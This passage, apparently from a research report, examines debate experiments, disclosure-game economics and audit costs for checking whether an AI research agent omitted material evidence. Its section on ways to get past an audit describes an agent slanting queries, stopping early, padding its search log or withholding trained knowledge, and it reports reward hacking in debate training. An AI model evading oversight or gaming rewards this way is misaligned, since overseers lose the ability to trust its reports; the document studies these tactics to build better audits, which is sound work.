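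Irving and colleagues tested the idea in a game where the only way to mislead was to select evidence. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, couldn't see. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't falsify. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the two programs chose the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start. An opposing model in an audit should likewise name the conclusion it disputes before it quotes anything.

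Kovařík and Carey (2019) worked out the theory of such games in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* In their model, both sides can reveal only true facts, and the judge doesn't allow for how the debaters selected them. Skilled debaters always lead the judge to the truth if each side has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on. With even one turn too few, the judge can end up completely wrong.

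When the pieces of evidence are independent, each side does best to show its strongest pieces, and the judge's error depends on what each side leaves out. In the hospital case, suppose the judge starts at even odds and each of the four favourable trials triples the odds of a benefit. The omitted trial with 300 patients divides the odds by 9, and the one with 450 patients divides them by 27.

| What the judge sees | Odds of a benefit | Probability of a benefit |
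|---|---|---|
| The four trials in the report | 81 to 1 | 99% |
| Two trials from each side | 1 to 27 | 4% |
| All six trials | 1 to 3 | 25% |

The opposing model corrects the false impression, but limiting each side to two trials leaves two favourable trials unmentioned, which creates a smaller error in the other direction. The overseer can avoid this by letting both sides show everything the materiality rule covers.

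### Judges who could not read the story

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading questions for one or two turns, but this did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), reported the first experiment to show that debate helps judges on a realistic task. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. A judge chose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story that the judge had never read. Two debaters who had the story argued for opposite answers. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote at most about 1.8% of a story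 per round.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time and had twice the space.

| | Two debaters | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judges' accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |

Judges with two debaters were more accurate than judges with a single adviser, even though they saw less of the story. The single advisers quoted more, but nobody challenged their choice of quotations, and those arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

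In 52% of the judges' wrong decisions with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. But in 46% of the wrong decisions after debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence from the story. These percentages are rough, because there were only about 25 wrong decisions of each kind. They still show that when an opponent points out no omissions, that is weak evidence that a report is complete, because even skilled debaters with the whole text overlooked useful passages.

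Judges also made avoidable errors. In a third of the debates they judged wrongly, they stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could respond. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

Adding an opponent did not produce the same gain with GPT-4. Judges were right 78% of the time with two GPT-4 debaters and 80% with a single GPT-4 adviser. The model quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right more often when the single GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), so an opponent had less deception to expose.

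A year later, stronger models did show a gain. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories and a tool that marked each quotation as verified or unverified. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time with two model debaters and 78% with a single adviser, while model judges did so 76% and 54% of the time. When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate with two debaters and less accurate with one adviser.

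Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, found smaller and less consistent gains on tasks where the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review this history in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and note that the advantage also shrinks in the story experiments when the judge can read the passage. They infer that some of the benefit comes from revealing evidence, not from better checking of arguments. This is encouraging for an audit of omissions, where the problem is hidden evidence.

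### What later experiments tested

More recent studies use harder questions and better models, but most no longer involve hidden evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, judge claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o acted either as the debaters or as a single adviser, and had reference sources to cite. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after a session with one adviser. A one-sided adviser was most dangerous for judges who began with the right answer and heard the adviser argue for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of them were still right at the end. The debaters could have exposed evidence that their opponents left out, but the study scored only whether the judge classified the claim correctly.

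Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, another copy criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's average F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points over the proposer alone in three of the five pairs and had no detectable effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judge did much less of its own checking when there was a critic. The judge could see the whole problem and the whole solution, so the experiment tested only correctness.

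*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, using claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve, and 57.6% isn't far above guessing. A confidence-weighted vote across several people did better, at 65.3%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The debaters had no source that the judges lacked, so the study tested correctness and the influence of prior beliefs, not omission.

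All of these studies used debate to help a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) also used it to train the debaters. One model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, and a weaker model acted as judge. If the judge gave the solver a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. Without a critic, the solver learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy eventually fell. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

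| Experiment | Main result for debate | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 84%, against 74% with one adviser | Correctness when only the debaters can read the source |
| Khan and colleagues | 88%, against 78% (human judges) | The same |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1%, against 60.0% | Correctness on disputed claims |
| Elasky and colleagues | Gains in three of five model pairs | Correctness of a fully visible answer |
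| Carro and colleagues | 57.6%, against 48.8% (human judges) | Correctness and prior beliefs |
| Kenton and colleagues | 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic | Correctness of mathematics answers |

The two story experiments come closest to testing omission, but even they scored the judge's final answer. None of these six experiments ran a direct test, which would remove a material trial from a research report, give the opposing model the sources, and count how often that model produced the missing trial and how often the judge accepted it.

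### What the opposing model can see and do

An opposing model with only the sources can show that a trial exists. If it also has the search log, it can show whether the first system found the trial, opened it and left it out. The coding rules of *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, require evidence of when an agent learned the fact it omitted, and a check for any later correction. A search result that arrived after the agent wrote a message can prove that the message was wrong, but not that the agent knew this at the time.

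The log also gives the opposing model a list of uncited documents to check one by one, so it doesn't have to work out what is missing from scratch. During this check, the overseer should withhold the first system's reasons for rejecting documents, since a reason like "less relevant than the others" might lead the opposing model to reject them too.

Whether the opposing model should be able to run new searches depends on the evidence pool. If the pool is a closed archive, the model needs access to every document, including those the first system's searches never returned. If the pool is only the results those searches returned, new searches are outside the audit's scope, though the overseer may still want to know what they find. If the pool is the open web, new searches are essential, because a first system that never searched for safety studies will have none in its log for the opposing model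 to quote. The harness should log the new searches too, so the judge can tell studies the first system found and ignored from those it never found.

The order of speaking can change the result. In Kovařík and Carey's theory, the last speaker has an advantage because the other side can't respond. They suggest testing for this by reversing the order. If the outcome changes much, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. Khan and colleagues had model judges read every debate in both orders. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work found that judges favoured the second speaker.

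The evidence on how many turns to allow is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent criticism provided most of the benefit. But Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver respond to the critic compensated for a weaker judge. In an audit of omissions, the first system should probably have one reply, because it may be able to show that the missing trial was retracted or duplicates one it cited. If the opposing model then gets another turn, it shouldn't introduce new evidence, because the first system can't respond to it.

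The reward matters most. An opposing model that earns its reward for defeating the report's conclusion has no reason to mention a favourable trial that the report also missed. Payment for each material omission removes this bias. To discourage weak objections, the overseer can pay one point for each omission the judge accepts and deduct *c* points for each one the judge rejects. If the judge would accept an objection with probability *p*, raising it earns on average

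*p − c(1 − p)*

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A deduction of one point therefore makes it worthwhile to raise objections with a better than even chance, and a deduction of three points raises the threshold to 75%. A very large deduction would silence the opposing model on borderline trials that the judge ought to see. Several small trials that matter only in combination should count as one omission.

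In training, the first system could lose whatever reward the opposing model gains, giving it a reason to report unfavourable evidence from the start. But it might also avoid the penalty by mentioning every document it found, so the overseer has to limit the report's length and require material findings to appear in the summary, not just in an appendix.

### Evidence that neither side mentions

Two systems arguing opposite sides may still both leave out evidence. If one argues that the supplement prevents confusion and the other that it doesn't, the trial that recorded falls helps neither of them win. A trial showing that the supplement works only in patients under 70 may weaken both arguments. Rewarding the opposing model for finding omissions instead of for winning gives it a reason to raise these trials. Two copies of one model might still cooperate, and Kovařík and Carey list collusion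 and selective evidence among the ways debate could fail. They suggest a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this might be even harder to judge than the original question.

One side can also defeat a true claim by staying silent. Kovařík and Carey consider a statement that is true only if several conditions all hold. The side defending it has to demonstrate each condition, while the other side only has to avoid helping. If the hospital's agent correctly concludes that the supplement is safe in eight groups of patients but has room to quote only five trials, a judge may reject the conclusion. The remedy is to give each side enough space for what it has to prove, even if the limits are unequal.

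Economists have studied the same problem in litigation. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes an earlier model in which producing evidence is costly and jurors naively treat the evidence they see as a random selection. When both litigants produce evidence, the jurors still make the decision they would have made with full information. This is a good argument for having an opponent, but the result depends on both sides producing evidence.

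Even a debate with accurate statements and the right verdict can leave a slanted impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this problem in a protocol where a debater states a long series of probabilities and loses if its opponent can show that one of them is off by more than a set tolerance. A debater can shift every number slightly in the same direction without exceeding the tolerance. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also check for discrepancies that persist over many rounds, which limits this strategy but doesn't eliminate every form of it. The equivalent in an audit is to let the opposing model object to a pattern, such as ten omissions that are each too small to be material but all favour the supplement.

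### Blind spots that both systems share

An opposing model can't quote a trial whose importance it fails to recognise. The reward increases its effort but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Even models from different companies make correlated errors, so the opposing model may miss the same trials as the first.

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking before deployment that the critic is better than the judge at the task and that the judge verifies what the critic claims. To test how well the opposing model detects omissions, the overseer can take reports that experts consider complete, delete one material trial from a copy of each, and see whether the model finds it. If it finds 20 out of 20, the overseer can be 95% confident that it detects at least 86% of trials of that kind. The deleted trials should include some that an AI system is likely to overlook, such as those published in Japanese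 or indexed under the chemical name.

A specialist can also help the opposing model. The hospital's pharmacist doesn't need to read the whole archive to suggest that the model look for fractures.

### Too many objections

A long report always omits something, so an opposing model can overwhelm the judge with true but trivial objections. Even a single fact can take up the other side's time. In Kovařík and Carey's model of debate, a dishonest debater reveals a true but misleading fact that seems to settle the question, and the honest debater has to spend one or more turns revealing the facts that explain it away. For example, the opposing model might quote a high number of falls in a trial, and the first system would then have to show that most of them happened before treatment began. If the judge runs out of patience before it does, the judge is left with a false impression.

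Training can make this worse. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge favoured long answers, so the critic's objections grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate. Limiting each objection to 150 words stopped this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated points fully. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

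Style also sways people when both sides have the same facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an argument designed to fix an early impression. These techniques moved decisions towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only manipulations that changed at least one model's verdict, so a typical attempt may have less effect. The study was too small to establish the effect of any single technique.

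An overseer can sharply limit these tactics by requiring each objection to be submitted on a fixed form that names the document, quotes the finding, identifies the conclusion it affects, and cites the part of the materiality rule that covers it. Before the judge sees an objection, software can reject it for misquoting the document or relying on a trial with too few patients. The overseer can also cap the number of objections and ask for the strongest first.

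If the opposing model follows that order, the judge can sometimes stop early. Kovařík and Carey point out that when the evidence is independent, no later item can be stronger than the last one shown. If the latest trial changed the odds by a factor of 1.5 and three objections remain, together they can change the odds by at most a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. The judge can stop if a change of that size wouldn't alter the recommendation.

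### Arguments that are too long to check

Some disputes depend on thousands of documents. The first system may claim that exactly 400 of the 10,000 documents in the pool are relevant, while the opposing model believes there are more. Irving and colleagues describe a way to settle this kind of disagreement without reading everything, using the example of counting prime numbers:

1. The first system divides the pool in half and gives a count for each half.
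2. The judge checks that the two counts add up to 400.
3. The opposing model points to a half whose count it believes is wrong.
4. They repeat the process with that half until one document remains.
5. The judge reads that document and decides whether it is relevant.

With 10,000 documents, this takes at most 14 divisions. The judge does some addition and reads one document.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Debate is efficient with your time*. One debater writes down every step of a calculation, the other points to a single step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation is a logical circuit with *s* basic operations, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

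The proof assumes that the debaters can find any error and that the judge can check a single step perfectly. Relevance is less clear-cut than arithmetic. In the counting procedure, an otherwise excellent system could lose because of one borderline document, and a single misclassified document doesn't show how many others were misclassified. The method therefore needs a precise rule for relevance and an opposing model that has assessed the whole pool and can identify which half contains the error. Elasky and colleagues mention newer protocols for arguments that are persuasive but hard to evaluate, but this work is so far theoretical.

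Without a capable opposing model, the judge can question the first system alone and choose the checks at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse this approach in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Each check is another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one, because the system may answer badly or the judge may make a mistake. If the system has wrongly labelled one of 500 documents immaterial, 100 independent random checks have about an 18% chance of including it. If each check of a correct label goes right 99% of the time, a report with no wrong labels is guaranteed only a 37% chance of passing all 100. An opposing model that has read the 500 documents can point the judge directly to the wrong label.

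## How a system can pass the audit and still hide something

The previous sections mostly took the system's search as given and looked for what it missed. A system that expects an audit could also change how it searches. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s. In their models, a seller can't lie about a product but can choose which facts to reveal. In later versions, the seller can also choose which facts to find out. These models are about people and firms, so their results are only predictions when applied to AI systems.

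### When silence gives the answer away

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good, fair or poor, and worth $9,000, $6,000 or $3,000 accordingly. The seller has an inspection report that proves the grade, and the buyer knows the seller has it.

1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would offer the average value, $6,000. The seller of a good car would do better to show the report and get $9,000.
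2. A silent seller must then have a fair or poor car, so the offer falls to $4,500. The seller of a fair car now shows the report and gets $6,000.
3. Only sellers of poor cars remain silent, so silence reveals the grade and the offer is $3,000.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a sealed box of apples to illustrate what economists call unraveling. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The result requires that the seller can't lie, disclosure is free, and the buyer knows the seller has the information. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result and notes that it assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A completeness check is meant to verify the same statement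 about an AI system's report.

The buyer must also be able to respond to small differences in quality. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) describes what can happen when the buyer can only accept or reject. If the price is fixed at $5,000, a buyer who expects an average car worth $6,000 will accept without seeing any report, so no seller gains by showing one. In another stable outcome, the buyer assumes the worst of every silent seller, so the good and fair sellers show their reports. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) finds that sellers can also withhold information when buyers have several options, as long as the number is finite.

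A hospital deciding whether to adopt a supplement also has only a few options, and if its staff already favour the supplement, a gap in the report may not change their decision. An overseer can make the more sceptical outcome more likely by announcing in advance that an undocumented search will count against the recommendation.

### When there may be nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers hold back forecasts that would affect their company's share price. In Dye's model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith solves a version with three possible values, which also applies to the used car example.

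Suppose a seller has had the car inspected with probability *q*, and a seller without an inspection can't prove it. If every inspected seller showed the report, silence would mean that there was no inspection, and buyers would offer $6,000. A seller with a poor report would then prefer to hide it. In equilibrium, sellers reveal good and fair grades and hide poor ones, and a silent seller is offered

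*[(q/3) × 3,000 + (1 − q) × 6,000] / [q/3 + (1 − q)]*

| Chance that the seller has a report | Offer to a silent seller | Gain from hiding a poor grade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5,250 | $2,250 |
| 90% | $3,750 | $750 |
| 99% | about $3,090 | about $90 |
| 100% | $3,000 | $0 |

A search log helps move the reader towards the bottom row. If the harness recorded that the agent opened the trial on falls, the agent can't claim it omitted the trial because it didn't know about it. The log does this only for evidence the agent encountered.

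The same reasoning applies to large collections. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) models a sender who drops unfavourable observations until the rest look like a complete dataset from a better world. For example, a sender with 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable results could drop 25 of the unfavourable ones, leaving a believable 80–20 split. The paper shows that this tactic is less effective when the receiver is more certain how much data the sender started with. A log that records 100 results would reveal that 25 are missing. Readers should also adjust their suspicion to how much evidence the system could access. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) shows that a receiver who expects the sender to have more evidence is more sceptical of an incomplete disclosure.

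A known search budget helps for a similar reason. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publishes one experiment and can then secretly run more. If the receiver knows the maximum number of experiments, the sender can account for every one to prove that none is hidden, even if some are deliberately uninformative. If the receiver doesn't know the maximum, suspicion of hidden experiments can reduce the sender's credibility. An agent limited to 20 searches can account for all 20 in the same way, as long as it has no other route to the web and the operator can't secretly run it again.

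A record can also be missing its beginning or its end. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang considers a hedge fund that can hide its earliest returns because investors don't know when trading began. The fund may still disclose some poor early returns, so a few unfavourable results don't prove that a record is complete. Registering the start of a run protects the beginning of the record, and depositing the final number of log entries protects the end.

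### When disclosure discourages search

If a searcher has to disclose everything it finds, it may prefer not to look. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) compares a setting where a decision maker sees all of an agent's tests with one where the agent tests in private and can disclose all its findings or none. The agent and the decision maker both want to keep a safe product and withdraw an unsafe one, but the decision maker is more cautious.

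Here is the model applied to the hospital, with invented numbers. The hospital starts out 80% confident that the supplement is safe and will withdraw it if its confidence falls below 70%. An agent can test for a fixed period at no cost. If the supplement is unsafe, the agent has a 63% chance of finding conclusive proof of harm by the end. If it is safe, the agent has an 86% chance of finding conclusive proof of safety. Finding nothing is therefore mild evidence of danger, and would lower the hospital's confidence to 60% by the end of the period.

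| Agent would withdraw below | Outcome | Hospital sees all tests | Agent tests in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% confidence | Unsafe supplement withdrawn | 42% | 63% |
| 40% confidence | Safe supplement kept | 100% | 100% |
| 55% confidence | Unsafe supplement withdrawn | 100% | 63% |
| 55% confidence | Safe supplement kept | 86% | 100% |

When the hospital can see the tests, the less cautious agent, with the 40% threshold, stops as soon as confidence falls to 70%, because further uneventful testing would make the hospital withdraw a supplement the agent wants to keep. When the tests are private, the same agent finishes them and reports any proof of harm, because such proof would change its own mind too. Private testing therefore lets the hospital catch more unsafe supplements without losing anything.

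The agent with the 55% threshold tests to the end whether testing is hidden or open. Secrecy therefore only deprives the hospital of evidence, leaving it worse off by its own standard. Herresthal finds more generally that hidden testing can benefit both sides when their conflict is large and the decision maker initially favours the product, but hurts the decision maker when the conflict is small.

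This assumes that testing is free, that finding nothing is bad news, that the hospital is willing to treat the agent's silence as a recommendation, and that the agent cares whether the supplement is safe. An agent that only wants the hospital to say yes won't test if the hospital already intends to say yes, so secrecy has no advantage. Herresthal also considers a compromise in which the decision maker sees the tests with some probability. For the agent with the 40% threshold, the best probability for the hospital is about 49%, just low enough to keep the agent testing.

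Herresthal applies the result to science, where a researcher who must register every experiment may avoid a follow-up that could cast doubt on a publishable finding. An AI system that runs experiments could face the same incentive. But the decision maker in the model can't order more tests, whereas an overseer of an AI system often can, which is a reason to keep the log and require additional searches.

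*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) shows that a sender can influence a decision without hiding anything it has learned. The sender investigates a yes-or-no question privately and at no cost, and always benefits if the receiver becomes more confident in "yes". If the sender can prove some findings that would raise the receiver's confidence above its starting level, the receiver ends up learning exactly what the sender learned. The sender then influences the decision only by choosing what not to find out, so comparing its log with its report would reveal no omissions.

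Escudé also finds that the receiver does best when only conclusive proof of "yes" is credible. Inconclusive good news then doesn't help the sender, so the sender has a reason to investigate fully. Research on a supplement rarely offers conclusive proof, but an overseer could apply a weaker version of this rule by giving no credit for a favourable conclusion until the agent has completed the required searches for harm.

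Private search can sometimes produce stronger evidence than public search. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a sender who can run any series of experiments in private and hide the later results, but not the earlier ones. In one example, a professor wants a raise from a dean who thinks there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good. The dean will give a small raise at 40% and a large one at 80%. If the dean can see which experiments the professor runs, the professor chooses a lenient test that raises the dean's belief to 40% half the time. In private, the professor could pass this test, run a second one and hide a failure, so the dean no longer trusts the lenient test. The professor then does best with a stricter test, which raises the dean's belief to 80% a quarter of the time. A sceptical reader can therefore force a sender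 to produce better evidence, but Lou's model assumes that the sender chooses the experiments freely and at no cost.

### Ways to get past an audit

A system could word its queries to avoid unwelcome results. It would then never retrieve the trial on falls, so its report would match its log. Sampling the returned results would miss the trial too, and so would an opposing model that could see only those results. An auditor who reads the queries may notice that none of them concerns safety, but to show that evidence is missing, someone has to sample a closed archive, run a known-item test or search again independently. Even then, the auditor usually can't tell whether the wording was deliberate or careless.

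Early stopping is easier to see because the log records the unused searches, and an auditor can continue from where the agent stopped. But comparing the log with the report would miss any evidence the agent had not yet reached. The correction based on selection probabilities isn't much help either, because the stopping effects that Xiao and colleagues measured were too unreliable to support a conclusion about a single question. An agent can also defeat a simple check for unused searches by using its last ten on trivial queries.

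A system could also fill the log with irrelevant material. Suppose it passed over 500 documents, ten of them relevant. An auditor who reads a random 100 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If extra searches bring the number passed over to 10,000 without adding any relevant documents, the chance falls to about 10%. The elusion rate also falls, from 2% to 0.1%, so the search looks better although the same ten documents are missing.

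Milgrom's theory explains the danger of letting the system guide an auditor through such a log. If a buyer can take in only a few facts, a seller can reveal the most favourable ones and leave out the rest. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people. Senders had a pool of true signals and could show only a limited number, either one or three. The smallest pool held just as many signals as the sender could show, and the largest held 50. Receivers knew the size of the pool.

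As the pool of signals grew, senders showed more favourable signals and receivers became more sceptical, but not sceptical enough. Receivers made similar mistakes whether senders selected signals or concealed them, but selection distorted decisions more overall because it was much more common. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to fill every available slot does little when the pool is large. Requiring a research report to cite at least ten sources would have the same weakness.

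An auditor can counter padding by fixing the pool before the search, sampling each query's results separately, and reading every document the materiality rule covers.

Knowledge from training is the hardest to audit. A model may have learned about the trial on falls before the job began, and no search log records that. An independent search can find the trial and prove that the report omitted it, but it can't show that the system knew about it. The overseer can ask the model about the supplement's harms in a separate session without search. An answer that mentions falls would be useful evidence, but a denial could mean that the model never learned about the trial, can't recall it or is withholding it.

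Requiring a source for every claim also has a drawback. *The Limits of Verifiability* considers a sender who knows more than the available evidence can prove. Tying the sender's claims to evidence improves communication if the two sides' interests differ enough, but worsens it if their interests are closely aligned. For example, a well-meaning model might recall a trial on falls but be unable to find it. The overseer can let the model list such leads separately, so that someone can follow them up without treating them as findings.

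| Behaviour | Checks that can reveal it | Checks that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that avoid unwelcome results | Archive sampling, known-item tests, independent search | Comparing log and report; sampling returned results |
| Early stopping | Last log entry, continuing the search | Comparing log and report |
| A padded log | Fixed pool, separate samples, reading by importance | A small random sample; the elusion rate alone |
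| Undisclosed knowledge from training | Direct questions; independent search, for the missing evidence only | Every check that relies only on the log |

### What AI systems have done so far

Researchers have observed behaviour that resembles most of these tactics, but they have not observed a system adopting them to get past an audit. Xiao and colleagues, and Xiao and Yu, found that early documents and a user's wrong suggestion can make searches one-sided, but ordinary anchoring could explain both results. Agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests left files untouched, a kind of early stopping that does not seem to require a strategic motive.

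The closest evidence that a system might pad its search log comes from Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, where a critic made ever longer objections, but it was padding its arguments rather than a log. Huang and colleagues' experiment offers only limited evidence about hiding knowledge that leaves no log. GPT-5.5 didn't mention that data was missing, but the evidence was in a log it had received, so its silence shows only that a model can fail to volunteer something it is able to identify.

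None of these experiments compared an agent that expected an audit with one that didn't. Researchers could give an agent the same questions with and without notice that someone would inspect its log, then compare its queries, stopping points and recall against a fixed archive. If the agent that expected an audit opened fewer unfavourable documents, that would support the prediction of strategic ignorance. If its recall improved, expecting an audit would have made its search better.

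### Training on audit results

Developers could also use audit results as a reward in training, in the hope that a system will learn to search thoroughly because that is the surest way to pass. Kenton and colleagues' main experiment offers some support, since training with a critic made the solver slightly better at mathematics. A reward could do the same for search if it depended on finding relevant documents in an archive whose contents the system couldn't influence.

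A system may learn to do whatever makes its search look thorough. *WebGPT*'s developers warned that their training rewarded convincing references over representative ones, and Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to win approval for wrong answers when it had no critic. Both cases show how a reward can favour persuading the evaluator over doing the task well, though neither involved search audits.

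Which of these happens probably depends on what the audit measures. Suppose the hospital's archive holds 30 relevant trials, and the agent opens 12 and reports nine. A reward that penalises only opened but unreported trials would count three omissions. The agent could remove all three by never opening those trials, and its recall against the archive would still be 30%. Rewarding the number of documents opened would remove that incentive but encourage the agent to open documents just to raise the count. Rewarding recall against the archive is better because the agent can improve its score only by finding and reporting more of the 30 trials.

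Even this reward could teach the agent search habits that suit only one archive. An overseer can check for this by keeping some audits out of training and making them differ from the training audits in subject, archive and kind of missing evidence. If recall rises in both sets, the system has probably learned to search better. If it rises only in the training audits, the system has learned to satisfy those audits. The reserved audits lose their value if developers repeatedly use them to choose which model to release, because that selection also favours models that happen to do well on those audits.

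## What an audit costs and which checks to do first

Suppose the hospital now lets its agent search the web for evidence on the supplement. The agent runs 40 queries, receives 800 distinct documents, opens 60 and cites 25. The harness has saved the text of all 800, and the hospital set its materiality rule before the run. An auditor could spend half an hour or nearly three working days on the resulting report. Almost all of the extra cost would be pay for people's time, because model calls are now cheap.

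### Prices and reading speeds

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A token is roughly three quarters of a word. Anthropic estimates 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper PDF. The plain text of a 6,000-word trial report, plus the auditor's instructions, comes to about 10,000 tokens. If the model replies in 500 tokens, reading the report costs five cents.

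Human reading costs far more. In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Pace and Zakaras of RAND studied 57 cases in which large companies had to hand over electronic documents, and found that review typically accounted for 73% of the cost. The highest claimed review speed was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. In that time, a trained speed reader can skim 600 words and understand about half of them.

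Prices for this work vary. In the winter 2026 survey behind ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse*, 30.2% of respondents put on-site legal review at $0.50 to $1.00 per document, and 22.6% put it higher. GW Law notes that per-document costs reported in studies of legal discovery differ tenfold to a hundredfold. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) timed a more uniform task, checking legal invoices. Lawyers took 194 to 316 seconds per invoice, and human review cost $4.27 on average. The fastest model took 3.6 seconds and cost a few cents at most. The researchers work for a legal software company.

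A clinical trial is harder to judge than most emails or invoices. The estimates here assume that a specialist, at $100 an hour, takes two minutes to decide whether a document is relevant and five minutes to check one that a model has flagged. At that rate, checking one flagged document costs as much as having Opus 5.5 read 167 documents.

### One audit from start to finish

| Check | Documents read | Model calls | Model cost | Human hours |
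|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 0 | 0 | $0 | 0.5 |
| Compare the opened documents with the report | 60 | 720 | $12 | 3 |
| Have a model read every unopened document | 740 | 740 | $37 | 5 |
| Have a person sample the documents the model rejected | 150 | 0 | $0 | 5 |
| Search again independently | About 400 new ones | 500 | $33 | 5 |
| Give an opposing model the evidence | 154 | 174 | $30 | 2 |
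| Total | | 2,134 | $112 | 20.5 |

The whole audit costs about $2,160, and model calls account for only 5% of that.

The auditor should start with the log, because half an hour is enough to spot failed searches, searches whose results went unused, and a lack of any queries about harm. If the log has unexplained gaps, the auditor should ask for a new run before starting any other checks.

The next check is to compare the opened documents with the report. If the report has six main conclusions, a support agent and a skeptic agent each read all 60 documents once per conclusion, which makes 720 readings. These would cost $36 at full price, but the total falls to about $12 because Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal input price when Opus 5.5 rereads text it has recently stored. A specialist then spends three hours on the 35 documents that the agent opened but didn't cite. Omissions found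 this way are the hardest to excuse, since the log proves that the agent received the text. But this check covers only 60 of the 800 documents.

The traditional way to check the other 740 documents is to read a random sample. A specialist who reads 150 of them has a 20% chance (150/740) of reading a single decisive document. If the sample contains nothing relevant, up to about 13 relevant documents may still be missing, at 95% confidence. Reading all 740 would take a specialist about 25 hours.

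A model can read all 740 documents for $37. The model in the Redgrave study found 87.7% of the relevant documents, but only 28.6% of the documents it selected were relevant. If 20 of the 740 are relevant, a model with those rates would flag about 61 documents, 18 of them relevant. A specialist could check the flagged documents in the five hours that the random sample takes.

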